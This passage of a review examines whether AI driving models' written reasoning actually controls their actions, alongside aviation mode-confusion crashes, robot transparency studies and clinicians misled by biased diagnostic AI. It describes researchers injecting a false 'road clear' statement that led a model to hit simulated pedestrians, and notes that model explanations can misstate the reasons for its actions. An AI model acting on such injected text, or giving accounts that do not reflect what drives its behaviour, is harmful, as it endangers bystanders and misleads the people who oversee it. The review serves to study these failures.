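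Replacing the text suggested that ORION's is the less trustworthy, contrary to the evidence above. Nguyen and colleagues took a text that ORION had written while braking and inserted it throughout a drive on an empty road. Inserting this text shortened the path planned for the next three seconds by 0.437 metres on average. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.429 metres, and the single word "depicts", repeated to the same length, by 0.846 metres.

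Inserted warnings of a pedestrian, an animal or a red light should have made ORION brake, but the car drove faster, at more than 8 metres per second compared with its usual 6.45. ORION's text therefore affects the car's path, but not through its meaning. This agrees with Manalu and colleagues' finding that reversing ORION's decision made no more difference than a paraphrase.

Alpamayo-1.5's path changed in line with the meaning of the sentence it received. A sentence about stopping for a pedestrian shortened the next two seconds of its path by 0.346 metres, and one about accelerating on a clear road lengthened them by 0.083 metres. The ADE does not show the direction of these changes. The effect built up in a continuous drive, and after 5.9 seconds a car that kept receiving a sentence about a stationary vehicle had travelled 20.1 metres less than usual.

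The researchers then put obstacles on the simulated road and inserted a false statement that the road was clear. Alpamayo-1.5 always stopped when it used its own text. With the false statement, it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. It still stopped every time for a car blocking the lane. The text seems able to override the images when the obstacle is small or off to one side, but not when it fills the view.

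Nguyen and colleagues call Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning strongly causal, whereas Manalu and colleagues describe the coupling in all four models as weak. Their findings differ less than these descriptions suggest. Both groups found that changing the meaning of Alpamayo-1.5's text changes its path, but they measured the effect against different standards. Testing in a simulator may also exaggerate the text's effect on the Alpamayo models. NVIDIA trained them on real footage, so simulated images are unfamiliar to them and may influence them less than usual, giving the text more influence. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat the effects they measured as upper limits. ORION learned to drive in this same simulator, so its results do not have this problem.

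In contrast, Chembu and colleagues found that Alpamayo-1.5's path did not change at all when they gave it several sentences that called for incompatible actions. They tested only one scene, so the result shows that the text sometimes has no effect, but not how often. The images in that scene may have left little doubt about what to do, as with the blocked lane in the simulator.

The two Alpamayo models also differ. The sentence about the pedestrian shortened Alpamayo-R1's path by only 0.043 metres. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to the reinforcement learning that NVIDIA added to Alpamayo-1.5, partly to make its text and actions agree. But they also report that the newer model has a stronger language component and more training data, while Manalu and colleagues describe the additional training as the only difference. If Nguyen and colleagues' description is right, nobody can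 yet credit reinforcement learning alone for the improvement.

### Checking every link

Foutter and colleagues take a stricter view of what an explanation should do. They divide a model's reasoning into a description of the scene (z₁), a justification (z₂) and a manoeuvre (z₃). The reasoning is faithful if these form a causal chain from the observation o to the action a:

o → z₁ → z₂ → z₃ → a.

In terms of probabilities, each item depends only on the one before it:

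P(a, z | o) = P(z₁ | o) · P(z₂ | z₁) · P(z₃ | z₂) · P(a | z₃).

If someone changed the manoeuvre in the text from "keep lane" to "turn right", a faithful model would turn right, because the images could affect the action only through the text.

Taken literally, the definition is too strict. The words "turn right" do not specify the radius of the turn or the position of the kerb, so a planner that received only those words would drive badly. AutoVLA, ORION and the Alpamayo models all use the images for such details. A workable definition would require the text to determine the manoeuvre but allow the images to determine its exact path.

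Testing the definition directly would mean intervening on every link, which is too slow to do throughout training. Foutter and colleagues instead check whether five pairs of items are consistent:

- the images and the scene description
- the scene description and the justification
- the justification and the manoeuvre
- the manoeuvre and the path
- the justification and the path.

The last check catches paths that match the manoeuvre's name but do not do what the justification requires. For example, if the manoeuvre is "slow down" and the justification is that a pedestrian is about to cross, a path on which the car loses a little speed and drives on fails this check.

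A model has to pass all five checks. If the chain of reasoning produced the action, every link would be consistent, so a failure at any link shows that the reasoning is not faithful. Passing all five does not prove that the reasoning is faithful, because a model could compute its path from the images alone and separately write a sensible account of the scene, the reason and the manoeuvre. All five pairs would then agree even though the text had no effect on the path. AutoVLA's accurate statements of direction come close to a real example of this.

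The researchers then used the checks to train a driving model. They had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro label examples as consistent or inconsistent, and its labels agreed with the majority of four human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the check. They trained a smaller model, Pinocchio, to reproduce these labels, and rewarded the driving model for accurate paths and for reasoning that Pinocchio labeled consistent.

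The model was trained on scenes from the United States and tested on about 20,000 scenes from Germany. Its reasoning passed all five checks in 61.4% of cases, compared with 57.5% for a model rewarded for reasoning like an expert's and 43.4% for one rewarded only for accurate paths. The paper reports these differences as gains of 4% and 18%, meaning percentage points. The model's average path error was 4.32 metres, slightly higher than the 4.17 metres with the path-only reward.

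The new model's advantage over the expert-like model came mostly from the two checks that involve the path. It did worse on the check between the images and the scene description, scoring 69.2% against 76.9%. Gemini supplied both the labels used for the reward and the final scores, so part of the gain may reflect Gemini's scoring tendencies. The higher score shows that the model's text and actions agree more often, but the checks cannot establish whether the text has more influence over the path.

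Foutter and colleagues expected faithful reasoning to help most in rare situations. They used Gemini to add hazards such as fires, falling cyclists and oncoming vehicles to 66 scenes, then counted how often a model recognised the hazard and responded to it for the stated reason. Their model did so in about five scenes (7.6%) and Alpamayo-1.5 in about three (4.6%), so both failed in more than 90% of scenes. The reported 1.6-fold improvement is a difference of about two scenes, which could easily be due to chance.

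The separate scores for text and path are more informative. The new model's planned path was a suitable response to the hazard in 31.8% of scenes, about twice Alpamayo-1.5's 15.4%, but its text was suitable in only 18.2%. In at least 13.6% of scenes, therefore, the model planned a suitable response without writing a suitable reason for it, so the stated reasoning cannot have prompted the response.

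### Training the path to obey the decision

The usual training data pair each recorded scene with one decision and one path, so a planner can learn to predict the path from the scene without using the written decision. *Commit2Drive* (Zhang, Shum and Breckon, 2026) removes this shortcut by training on several decisions for the same scene, each with its own path. If the images are identical and only "stop" or "accelerate" differs, the planner has to use the decision to get both paths right.

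Their model first writes one of four speed decisions (stop, slow, keep or accelerate) with a target, such as the distance in which to stop. The planner receives that decision in a fixed format. In a simulator, the planned path contradicted the stated decision in 1.8% of frames, compared with 83.5% for MindDrive, an earlier model with the same general layout that was tested on a larger set of routes. When the researchers forced a different decision on each model, their model followed it in at least 99% of frames, and MindDrive did so in 27% to 30%.

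Because the researchers changed the decision themselves, this is evidence of causation, not just of agreement. The evidence covers only the decision, not steering, and the model could still stop for one reason and write down another. Without the extra decisions in training, the share of contradictions rose from 2.0% to 25.0%, which suggests that the low rate depended more on the training data than on the network's design.

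Even when a plan follows the model's stated decision, the car may move differently, because it starts on one plan and replaces it with another moments later. As a result, the stated decision differed from the car's actual motion in 52.4% of frames, so a passenger who read "slow" on a screen could not count on the car to slow down.

Making the text control the action also increases the effect of errors in the text, as the collisions with simulated pedestrians showed. Zhang and colleagues try to reduce this danger by ruling out decisions that would be unsafe or illegal in the scene, such as accelerating towards a red light. These limits depend on the model's own perception, so they can't rule out a decision that is unsafe or illegal because of something the model failed to detect.

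## What users and bystanders can see: modes, motion and answers

Most people who live or work with a machine never see its activations, so they have to rely on what it displays, how it moves and, if it can talk, how it answers questions. A well-documented airliner crash shows that even trained professionals can misread a display that is working correctly.

### A mode change that nobody noticed

An autopilot has several modes, and each determines what the system controls and what it aims for. Mode confusion happens when the people in charge believe the system is in one mode but it is in another.

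On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 operated by Asiana Airlines approached San Francisco too low and too slowly and hit a seawall in front of the runway. Three of the 307 people on board died. According to the NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, the aircraft had been too high earlier in the approach, and the pilot flying it wanted to descend faster. The pilot selected a mode called "flight level change", which takes the aircraft to the altitude the crew has entered. FlightGlobal reports that the crew had entered 3,000 feet, in case they had to abandon the landing, and that the aircraft was at about 1,600 feet. The autopilot therefore began to climb.

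The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This also changed the mode of the autothrottle, a separate system that adjusts engine power to keep a chosen speed. In its new mode, HOLD, the autothrottle leaves the levers where they are and does not control speed. The two pilots and the observer in the cockpit did not notice the change. At 500 feet the aircraft had slowed to the correct 137 knots, but it kept slowing because the engines were still at idle. The crew became aware of the problem at about 200 feet. They did not try to climb away until the aircraft was below 100 feet, when it could no longer do so.

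The automation had not broken down, but the cockpit display showed the word HOLD, which someone unsure of the system could easily take to mean that it was holding the speed. Asiana argued that the crew had reasonably expected the autothrottle to keep the aircraft fast enough. KQED reports that US and European regulators had warned Boeing about this behaviour. The NTSB put the crew's handling of the approach first among the causes, but also listed the complexity of the automation, which Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described inadequately.

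Christopher Hart, then the NTSB's acting chairman, said that the crew had "over-relied on automated systems that they did not fully understand", according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. Yet the pilot told investigators that he lacked confidence in some of the aircraft's systems. People can distrust a machine in general and still rely on it for a function it is not performing.

The NTSB recommended, among other things, that Boeing develop better training on the autothrottle's modes. Training may help, but it leaves the design unchanged, and the modes could still mislead another tired crew.

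### A function missing from the manual

In the Asiana crash, the crew had a display and some description of the system, but pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX at first had neither for MCAS, a function that could push the nose down without their command. MCAS was meant to act when the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, and it took this angle from a single sensor. WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures* reports that faulty data from that sensor made MCAS force two aircraft into repeated dives. A Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019, killing 157, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020).

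In 2016, Boeing expanded MCAS to work at low speeds too. Hours after the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved this redesign, Boeing asked to remove references to MCAS from the flight crew manual, and the FAA agreed, according to passages of the congressional report that AirInsight quotes. Boeing also rejected adding an indicator light for MCAS, according to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Final Committee Report*.

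Boeing assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would respond to an unwanted activation within four seconds. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* describes an early simulator trial in which one of the company's test pilots took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA about the trial. An airline pilot who had never heard of the function would probably need longer, because they would first have to work out what was moving the nose.

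Boeing told airlines about MCAS after the first crash, but the second crash happened anyway. A crew that knows a function exists may still be unable to recognise it among several alarms and overcome it in time.

### What drivers know about their assistance systems

Pilots train on a particular type of aircraft, while most drivers get no training on driver assistance. In a 2019 experiment, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) showed 80 people videos of a Mercedes instrument panel as the car's assistance features worked or stopped working. Most viewers could tell when the car had adjusted its speed. They had more trouble understanding why the system had not detected a vehicle far ahead, and half of them received brief training that did not solve this problem.

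Even regular users seem to misunderstand driver assistance systems. In 2022 IIHS surveyed about 600 regular users of three systems that all require constant supervision. Of these, 53% of General Motors Super Cruise users, 42% of Tesla Autopilot users and 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users said they were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving. The survey measured comfort, not knowledge, and Super Cruise does let drivers take their hands off the wheel on some roads. Still, a display that correctly shows "assistance on" doesn't help much if the driver misunderstands what "assistance" means.

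### Showing what, why and what next

In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed the situation-awareness-based transparency model, which sorts the information a machine can give its supervisor into three levels. Level 1 covers what the machine is doing, including its current state, goals and plan. Level 2 adds its reasons and the constraints it works under. Level 3 adds what it expects to happen and how uncertain that is. In *Explainable Embodied Agents Through Social Cues*, Wallkötter, Tulli and colleagues (2019) trace the levels to an older theory that people keep track of a situation by perceiving its elements, understanding them and predicting their future state.

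For a care robot, level 1 might be "going to the kitchen", level 2 "the nine o'clock medicine is still in its box" and level 3 "back in two minutes, if the door is open". The word HOLD in the Asiana cockpit was level 1 information. A level 3 display might have warned that at the current engine power the aircraft would soon be too slow to fly safely.

Mercado and colleagues (2016) tested the model with people who supervised a team of simulated unmanned vehicles. A software agent recommended plans, some of them wrong, and the interface showed level 1 alone, levels 1 and 2, or all three. People were better at accepting good plans and rejecting bad ones when the interface showed more levels. They also trusted the agent more, and their workload did not measurably rise.

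More information can also make people perform worse. Wright and colleagues (2016) had people guide a simulated convoy with advice from a route-planning agent that was right 66% of the time. Showing the agent's reasons made people better at rejecting its bad advice. Adding more detail to those reasons lowered their performance, and they accepted more bad advice again. If both experiments are right, the amount of information matters less than whether a busy person can use it to spot an error.

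Results on trust vary too. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) cites studies in which transparency increased trust, others in which only the robot's reliability affected trust, and an argument that information people cannot interpret may reduce it. The paper also notes that many researchers see a trade-off between trust and workload.

Their own experiment shows why some details are worth reading. Participants searched simulated buildings for gunmen, with a robot advising them whether to wear light or heavy armour. A search took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy armour, but meeting gunmen in light armour added 20 seconds. If the chance of gunmen is p, a search in light armour takes 3 + 20p seconds on average, which is faster than heavy armour only when p is below 20%. If the robot just reports "no gunmen", the participant can't tell whether the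 risk is 5% or 30%. At its medium transparency level, the robot displayed a bar showing the level of danger, which can help the participant choose.

Akash and colleagues then let software vary the amount of information in real time. The software estimated trust from how often people followed the advice, and workload from how long they took to respond. The researchers conclude that this approach can optimise the joint performance of person and robot. It also uses transparency to steer the supervisor, who may not know that the software is withholding information.

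### Motion that reveals a goal

People nearby can often see a robot's arm or a car's path even when they aren't looking at a display. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) call motion legible if an observer can infer its goal early. They contrast it with predictable motion, which is what an observer who knows the goal expects.

Their model assumes that observers expect robots to move efficiently. Suppose a robot starts at s and has reached q. The observer's belief that it is heading for goal G is

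P(G | s→q) ∝ P(G) · exp(−C(s→q) − V(q, G)) / exp(−V(s, G)).

Here P(G) is the belief before the robot moves, C(s→q) is the cost of the movement so far, and V(q, G) is the lowest possible cost of getting from q to G. The belief is high if the movement so far would be an efficient start towards G and a wasteful start towards anything else. The legibility of a whole path of duration T is the average belief in the true goal, with more weight on early moments:

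L = Σ P(G | s→q(t)) · (T − t) / Σ (T − t).

In a simple example, a robot is reaching for one of two cups on a table. Both cups are 40 cm ahead of its gripper, one 30 cm to the left and the other 30 cm to the right, so each is 50 cm away. The robot is reaching for the right-hand cup, but an observer initially considers both equally likely. Each 10 cm of travel costs one unit. Halfway along a straight path, the gripper is 25 cm from the right-hand cup and about 49 cm from the other. The remaining costs are 2.5 and 4.92, so the observer's probability that the robot is reaching for the right-hand cup is 1 / (1 + e^(2.5 − 4.92)), or 0.92.

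The table compares this path with two others, all at constant speed. The score uses the beliefs at one quarter, half and three quarters of the way, with weights of 3, 2 and 1.

| Path to the right-hand cup | Length | Belief at ¼ | Belief at ½ | Belief at ¾ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 50 cm | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Slight bend, through a point 20 cm right and 10 cm ahead | 54 cm | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
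| Sideways first, then straight ahead | 70 cm | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

The straight path is the most efficient but the hardest to interpret, because its first few centimetres would also be a fairly good start towards the left-hand cup. Moving sideways first rules out that cup sooner but makes the path 40% longer. The slightly bent path provides well over half of the improvement and is only 8% longer. In practice, planners must limit the extra distance, because too large a detour would puzzle an observer who expects efficient motion.

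Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015) tested legible motion with people who worked alongside a robot arm. It led to smoother collaboration than predictable motion, and motion planned only to reach the goal and avoid collisions could harm coordination. The legibility model assumes that the observer knows all the possible goals. It also needs a planner that can compare paths. A vision-language-action model instead produces movements like those in its training data, so its movements are legible only if the people who demonstrated them moved legibly.

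When a robot has to guess what its user wants, it can also show the guess. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) studied an assistive robot that shared control with its user and inferred the user's goal. Across 25 participants and two tasks, showing or announcing the inferred goal made the robot's goal match the user's more often and reduced corrections. Participants preferred seeing the goal to hearing it. The amount of detail they wanted depended on the complexity of the task, and the robot did not have to show as much as possible to be trusted.

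### Signals to pedestrians

Pedestrians need to understand what a robotaxi will do without reading a manual, so designers have proposed lights, symbols and text on the outside of the car, partly to replace a driver's eye contact and gestures. It is unclear how much drivers and pedestrians use such signals now. Lee and colleagues (2021) observed 701 encounters between road users in three European countries and found that hand gestures, flashing headlights and horns were rare, and that pedestrians mostly relied on how the vehicle moved.

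Rothenbücher and colleagues (2016) hid a driver inside a car-seat costume so the car appeared to drive itself, then filmed how people reacted at a crosswalk and a traffic circle. The 67 participants generally managed without special signals, but had difficulty when the car moved into the crosswalk just as they were about to step out. Slowing early and noticeably is a form of legible motion, and the signal is hard to fake because the car really is slowing down.

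The lights and text that automated cars display to pedestrians can be wrong. Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz (2019) put 18 people in a virtual street with automated cars, and one group met cars whose displays sometimes gave false information. Participants trusted the displays highly from the start. Their trust dropped sharply after an error but recovered very quickly, and so did their crossing behaviour. The group was small and nobody could get hurt, so the results may not carry over to a real street. A "safe to cross" sign can only reflect what the car has detected, and the car may not have detected a cyclist overtaking on the far side. A sign that shows only what the car itself is doing, such as "stopping", does not assure pedestrians that the rest of the road is clear.

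### Watching a robot decide

Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, tested whether strangers understand a robot better if they can watch its decision process live. Their robot, R5, was a small tracked vehicle that searched an area for people. It had six "drives", or possible goals, ranked by priority, such as roaming, backing away from an obstacle, checking whether a warm object was a person, and sleeping to save its battery. A screen showed each drive as a labelled box that lit up when the drive became active.

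In one experiment, 45 people watched a video of the robot, and about half of them also saw the display. In the other, 55 adults at a science centre watched the robot itself, with the display on or off at different times. Everyone then described in their own words what the robot was doing and why. A researcher scored the answers from 0 to 6 without knowing which group each person was in.

| | Without display | With display |
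|---|---|---|
| Accuracy out of 6, video | 1.86 | 3.39 |
| Accuracy out of 6, real robot | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Said they understood its objective, video | 68% | 74% |
| Said they understood its objective, real robot | 50% | 89% |
| Thought it was "thinking", video | 36% | 65% |
| Thought it was "thinking", real robot | 46% | 56% |

Accuracy nearly doubled in both experiments, a large effect given that nobody explained the display. However, the labels included phrases such as "detect human", so viewers could read part of the correct answer off the screen. The questions did not ask what the robot would do in a new situation, which a person living with it would need to know. Some viewers who saw the display still badly misunderstood the robot, and even people with science degrees suggested that it was mapping the room or looking for certain colours.

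Participants also overestimated their understanding. Among those who watched the real robot with the display, 89% said they understood its objective, but their average score was 3.52 out of 6. In *Dynamics of Mental Models*, Gebellí, Garell and colleagues (2025) tracked users of an autonomous robot in a healthcare centre for five weeks and similarly found that what people thought they understood differed notably from what they did understand. Studies that only ask people whether an explanation helped can therefore be misleading.

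Follow-up studies have had mixed results. Wortham and Rogers, in *The Muttering Robot*, had a robot speak its choices aloud and found an improvement similar to that from the visual display. Rotsidis, Theodorou and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, put the display on a phone, where it appeared next to the robot in the camera image. Of the 20 people who used it, 17 said they would trust such a robot in their home, compared with 11 of the 20 who did not. The paper reports this difference as statistically significant, but an exact test, which is better suited to such small groups, gives about an 8% probability of a gap this large arising by chance.

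The phone study did not measure how well people understood the robot. It suggests that users trusted the robot more because they could see that it had no recording equipment. Yet one participant in the group with the app said the robot was "occasionally taking pictures". If trust rises while such misunderstandings remain, the display may be reassuring people for the wrong reasons.

A live display can also make a machine seem more like a person. More video viewers thought R5 was thinking when they could see its drives, although this difference was not significant for the real robot. *Effects of Transparency in Humanoid Robots* (Mellmann, Arbuzova and colleagues, 2024) reports signs from a pilot study that showing the robot Pepper's goals led people to attribute more agency to it.

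In a harder test, people have to use what they have learned. In *Improving HRI through robot architecture transparency* (2021), 81 people tried to teach a simulated robot the names of three areas in an apartment. Of the 21 who saw a live display of the robot's decision process, 17 succeeded, compared with 13 of the 20 in the baseline group. This difference of a few people may be due to chance. The display did not measurably improve their answers to three-option questions about how the robot worked. The baseline group scored 39% on these questions, where guessing would score 33%, even after watching an eight-minute video that contained the answers.

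Another group programmed part of the robot's behaviour before using it. They learned more about its structure, but only 12 out of 20 completed the task, partly because the programming took so much of their time. Many participants who failed had talked to the robot as if it were a chatbot, apparently because the interface looked like a messaging app. The accurate diagram below the interface did not correct this impression.

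Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson (2017), in *Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection of autonomous robots*, recommend that users be able to ask for a robot's goals, progress, sensor inputs, capabilities and reliability, along with any unexpected events. They warn against showing all of it at once. A planner like R5's can activate parts of its plan thousands of times a minute, too often for anyone to follow, so designers have to choose what to leave out.

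### Robots that answer questions

If a robot can answer questions, each user can ask for the information they need. Hayes and Shah (2017) built a system that answers three kinds of question about a robot's controller: when it does something, what it does in a given situation, and why it did not do something else. Their software recorded the controller as it ran, built a statistical model of its behaviour and searched that model for the conditions that distinguish one action from another. For example, it might answer that the robot picks up a part when the part is on the belt and the robot's gripper is empty. The answers describe patterns in the recorded behaviour, so they can be wrong about situations that the recordings do not cover.

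Many newer robots can use a language model to explain themselves in fluent sentences. *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (2025) warns that these explanations can contain invented details or fail to reflect the robot's internal reasoning. The written reasons that driving models produce have the same problem.

Asking a robot "What would you do if I fell?" has one advantage over asking "Why did you do that?" in that someone can test the answer. A care worker can lie down on a mat and see whether the robot calls for help. To produce the answer, the robot's software could run its control policy on a simulated fall and report the result, instead of having a language model make up a plausible reply. The answer's accuracy would depend on how closely the simulation resembled a real fall.

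Asking users to predict a robot's behaviour is also a good way to test how well they understand it. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) proposes teaching people a robot's policy with demonstrations that include deliberately poor behaviour, and asking them to explain their beliefs about the policy as they learn. It evaluates the teaching by how well they predict the robot's path in new surroundings.

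Users also need to know what they can ask for. Leite and colleagues (2025) had 120 people talk to a social robot in a restaurant setting. Participants preferred a robot that explained its capabilities in advance, and they adjusted their behaviour to it.

### Deciding when to trust a general-purpose robot

A robot driven by a vision-language-action model will accept almost any task, including ones it has never tried, so its user has to judge whether it is likely to succeed. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied how people without robotics experience make that judgement. They showed online participants 16 household tasks from published tests of three robot models, including OpenVLA, and analysed the answers of 101 people. The robots had succeeded about 66% of the time on average.

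Before each task, participants saw up to four kinds of information: the robot's estimated success rate, its most likely way of failing, and the same two facts for a similar task it had already tried. They then watched a video of a success or a failure, chosen at random in proportion to the real success rate. Trust and confidence were higher when success rates were higher, as they should be. Each kind of information made people feel better informed. Success rates did this more than descriptions of failures, but people valued the descriptions too. For example, someone who knows that a robot tends to drop vases can stand ready to catch one, which they wouldn't know to do from an 80% success rate alone.

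The "estimates" in this study were real test results that the researchers had relabelled, so they were more accurate than a robot's own forecast might be. Even real results can look more precise than they are. For example, participants saw a success rate of 80%, based on four successes in five attempts. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 28% to over 99%.

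People also have to revise their trust as they watch a robot work. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed people videos of a robot picking up and placing objects, then had them bet money on the robot or a coin toss. Failures lowered the robot's perceived reliability, and later successes restored it without any apology or explanation. A success right after a failure raised perceived reliability as much as one with no failure before it. This is sensible if the failure was a one-off, but people would also regain trust in a policy that succeeds from most starting positions and always fails from a few, even though it had not improved.

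In an emergency, people may follow a robot even after seeing it perform poorly. Robinette and colleagues (2016) had a robot guide 26 people to a meeting room, and for half of them it performed poorly on the way. When artificial smoke then filled the corridor and an alarm sounded, all 26 followed the robot instead of leaving the way they had come in.

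## Medical assistants: explanations and the decisions of clinicians

In randomised experiments, explanations have mostly done little to help clinicians reject a model's wrong advice. Regulators had hoped that doctors would catch a model's mistakes if they could see its reasons, because doctors spend years learning to question a diagnosis, whereas the people who followed a faulty robot through the smoke had no training in judging its advice. The harm that wrong advice can do depends on which people or safeguards come between the assistant's output and the patient.

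### Who acts on the patient

Some assistants only give advice. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes software that recommends an insulin dose and shows how much each piece of patient data contributed to the recommendation. The physical action is the injection, and the doctor, the nurse or the patient can prevent it.

Other assistants monitor patients and raise alarms. *Explainable artificial intelligence model to predict acute critical illness* presents an early-warning system that displays the measurements behind each risk score. For one patient with a 76.2% risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the main measurements were fast breathing, a fast pulse and a low level of albumin, a blood protein. Staff again act at the bedside and can dismiss a false alarm, but they have no alarm to review if the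 system misses a case.

A surgical robot acts directly on tissue, and the surgeon must be able to stop it while it is moving. This is easy with most of today's robots because the surgeon controls every movement. Researchers grade surgical robots from level 0 (no autonomy) to level 5 (full autonomy). The review *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* reports that, of 49 robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between 2015 and 2023, 86% were at level 1, where the robot only assists, and 6% were at level 3. It found no robot at level 4 or 5 in clinical use.

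*Surgery 4.0* nevertheless puts laser eye surgery and robotic bone milling at level 4, because the machine cuts by itself once the surgeon has set the parameters or approved a plan. The two reviews disagree more about how to label the machines than about what the machines do. In both procedures the surgeon can inspect the whole plan before the first cut, but not with a learned policy that computes its movements during the operation.

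### From patient data to treatment

Suppose an 84-year-old woman arrives at a hospital struggling to breathe. She may have pneumonia, which is treated with antibiotics, or heart failure, which is treated with drugs that remove excess fluid. Staff record her symptoms and take a chest X-ray. Software analyses the X-ray and displays an 85% probability of pneumonia. A doctor prescribes antibiotics, and a nurse starts the drip. Before prescribing, the doctor can check five things.

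- **Inputs.** The doctor can confirm that the X-ray is recent, clear and of the right patient. The software may also lack relevant facts, such as an earlier heart attack.
- **Confidence.** The 85% is informative only if the model is well calibrated for patients like her. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* found that physicians were more accurate than a model on the chest X-rays where the model had low confidence. The model was often more accurate where the physicians were unsure. Letting the model go first and defer to physicians when it was uncertain worked better than either alone.
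- **Explanation.** This may be a heat map on the X-ray, a list of measurements or a paragraph of reasoning. A bright patch outside the lungs should make the doctor suspicious.
- **Known limits.** The manufacturer may have disclosed, for example, that it tested the software on few patients over 80.
- **Past performance on similar patients.** Suppose the software detects 90% of pneumonia cases and correctly clears 90% of other patients. If 50 out of 100 patients have pneumonia, it flags 45 of them and 5 of the others, so 90% of its positive results are right. If only 10 out of 100 have pneumonia, it flags 9 of them and 9 of the others, and only half of its positive results are right.

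A doctor can check the system's inputs at the bedside but must rely on others to collect and publish data on its limits and past performance.

### Biased advice with a heat map

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known experiment on explanations and wrong advice. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read case descriptions of acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray, and estimated how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

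Each clinician first judged two cases without AI and then six with a model's predictions. Three of the predictions came from a standard model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also received a saliency map, shown as a heat map on the X-ray.

| | Change in accuracy without heat map | Change in accuracy with heat map |
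|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to an accuracy of 73.0% without AI. Adding heat maps to the biased model's predictions improved clinicians' accuracy by 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), which may be due to chance. Even at the top of that range, clinicians would have been about 4 points less accurate than without AI.

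The maps accurately showed what the model was using. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they highlighted features such as low bone density, which is a sign of age, not pneumonia. To benefit, clinicians had to notice that the highlighted areas lay outside the lungs and work out that the model was using age as a shortcut, but too few did.

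Heat maps may add little even when the model is unbiased. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans in a study that *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rates among the most reliable. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they received the model's prediction. Adding a heat map raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant.

Experience gives some protection against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. These figures show how strongly a suggestion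 can influence even an expert, but they don't predict error rates in a clinic, because a real product that was wrong 30% of the time would probably lose its users' trust.

### Language models that give reasons

A language model can write out an argument, which a doctor can check against medical knowledge more easily than a heat map. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks et al., 2026) tested such explanations with 101 US radiologists and 20 published cases. One group worked without AI. The others received output from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

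Radiologists who received step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than without AI and 7.2 points higher than with a bare diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors, but their figures on how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model only partly support this. The ranges in the table reflect whether the model's explanation was correct.

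| Format | Model's own accuracy | Radiologists agreed when it was right | Radiologists agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list (first entry) | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists accepted wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with a bare diagnosis. The reasoning appears protective only when compared with a ranked list of five diseases. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that such a list seems complete and discourages doctors from thinking of a sixth. That is plausible, but the model was wrong on seven cases in the list format and four in the reasoning format, and some wrong diagnoses are more convincing than others. A radiologist might also have reached the same wrong diagnosis unaided.

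Part of the gain came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right more often when it wrote out its reasoning. After adjustment for this, the results still favoured the reasoning format. The reasoning gave no significant benefit in another analysis, which kept only the cases in which the model's correctness did not vary between formats. This analysis may understate the benefit because it leaves out the cases in which the formats differed most.

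Radiologists who rejected a wrong diagnosis did not always find the right one. In the reasoning group, the average radiologist rejected about 2.8 of GPT-4's 4 wrong diagnoses and up to 1.5 of its 16 correct ones. The group still scored lower than GPT-4 alone, so at most about half of the rejections of wrong diagnoses can have led to the right one.

### Training and second opinions

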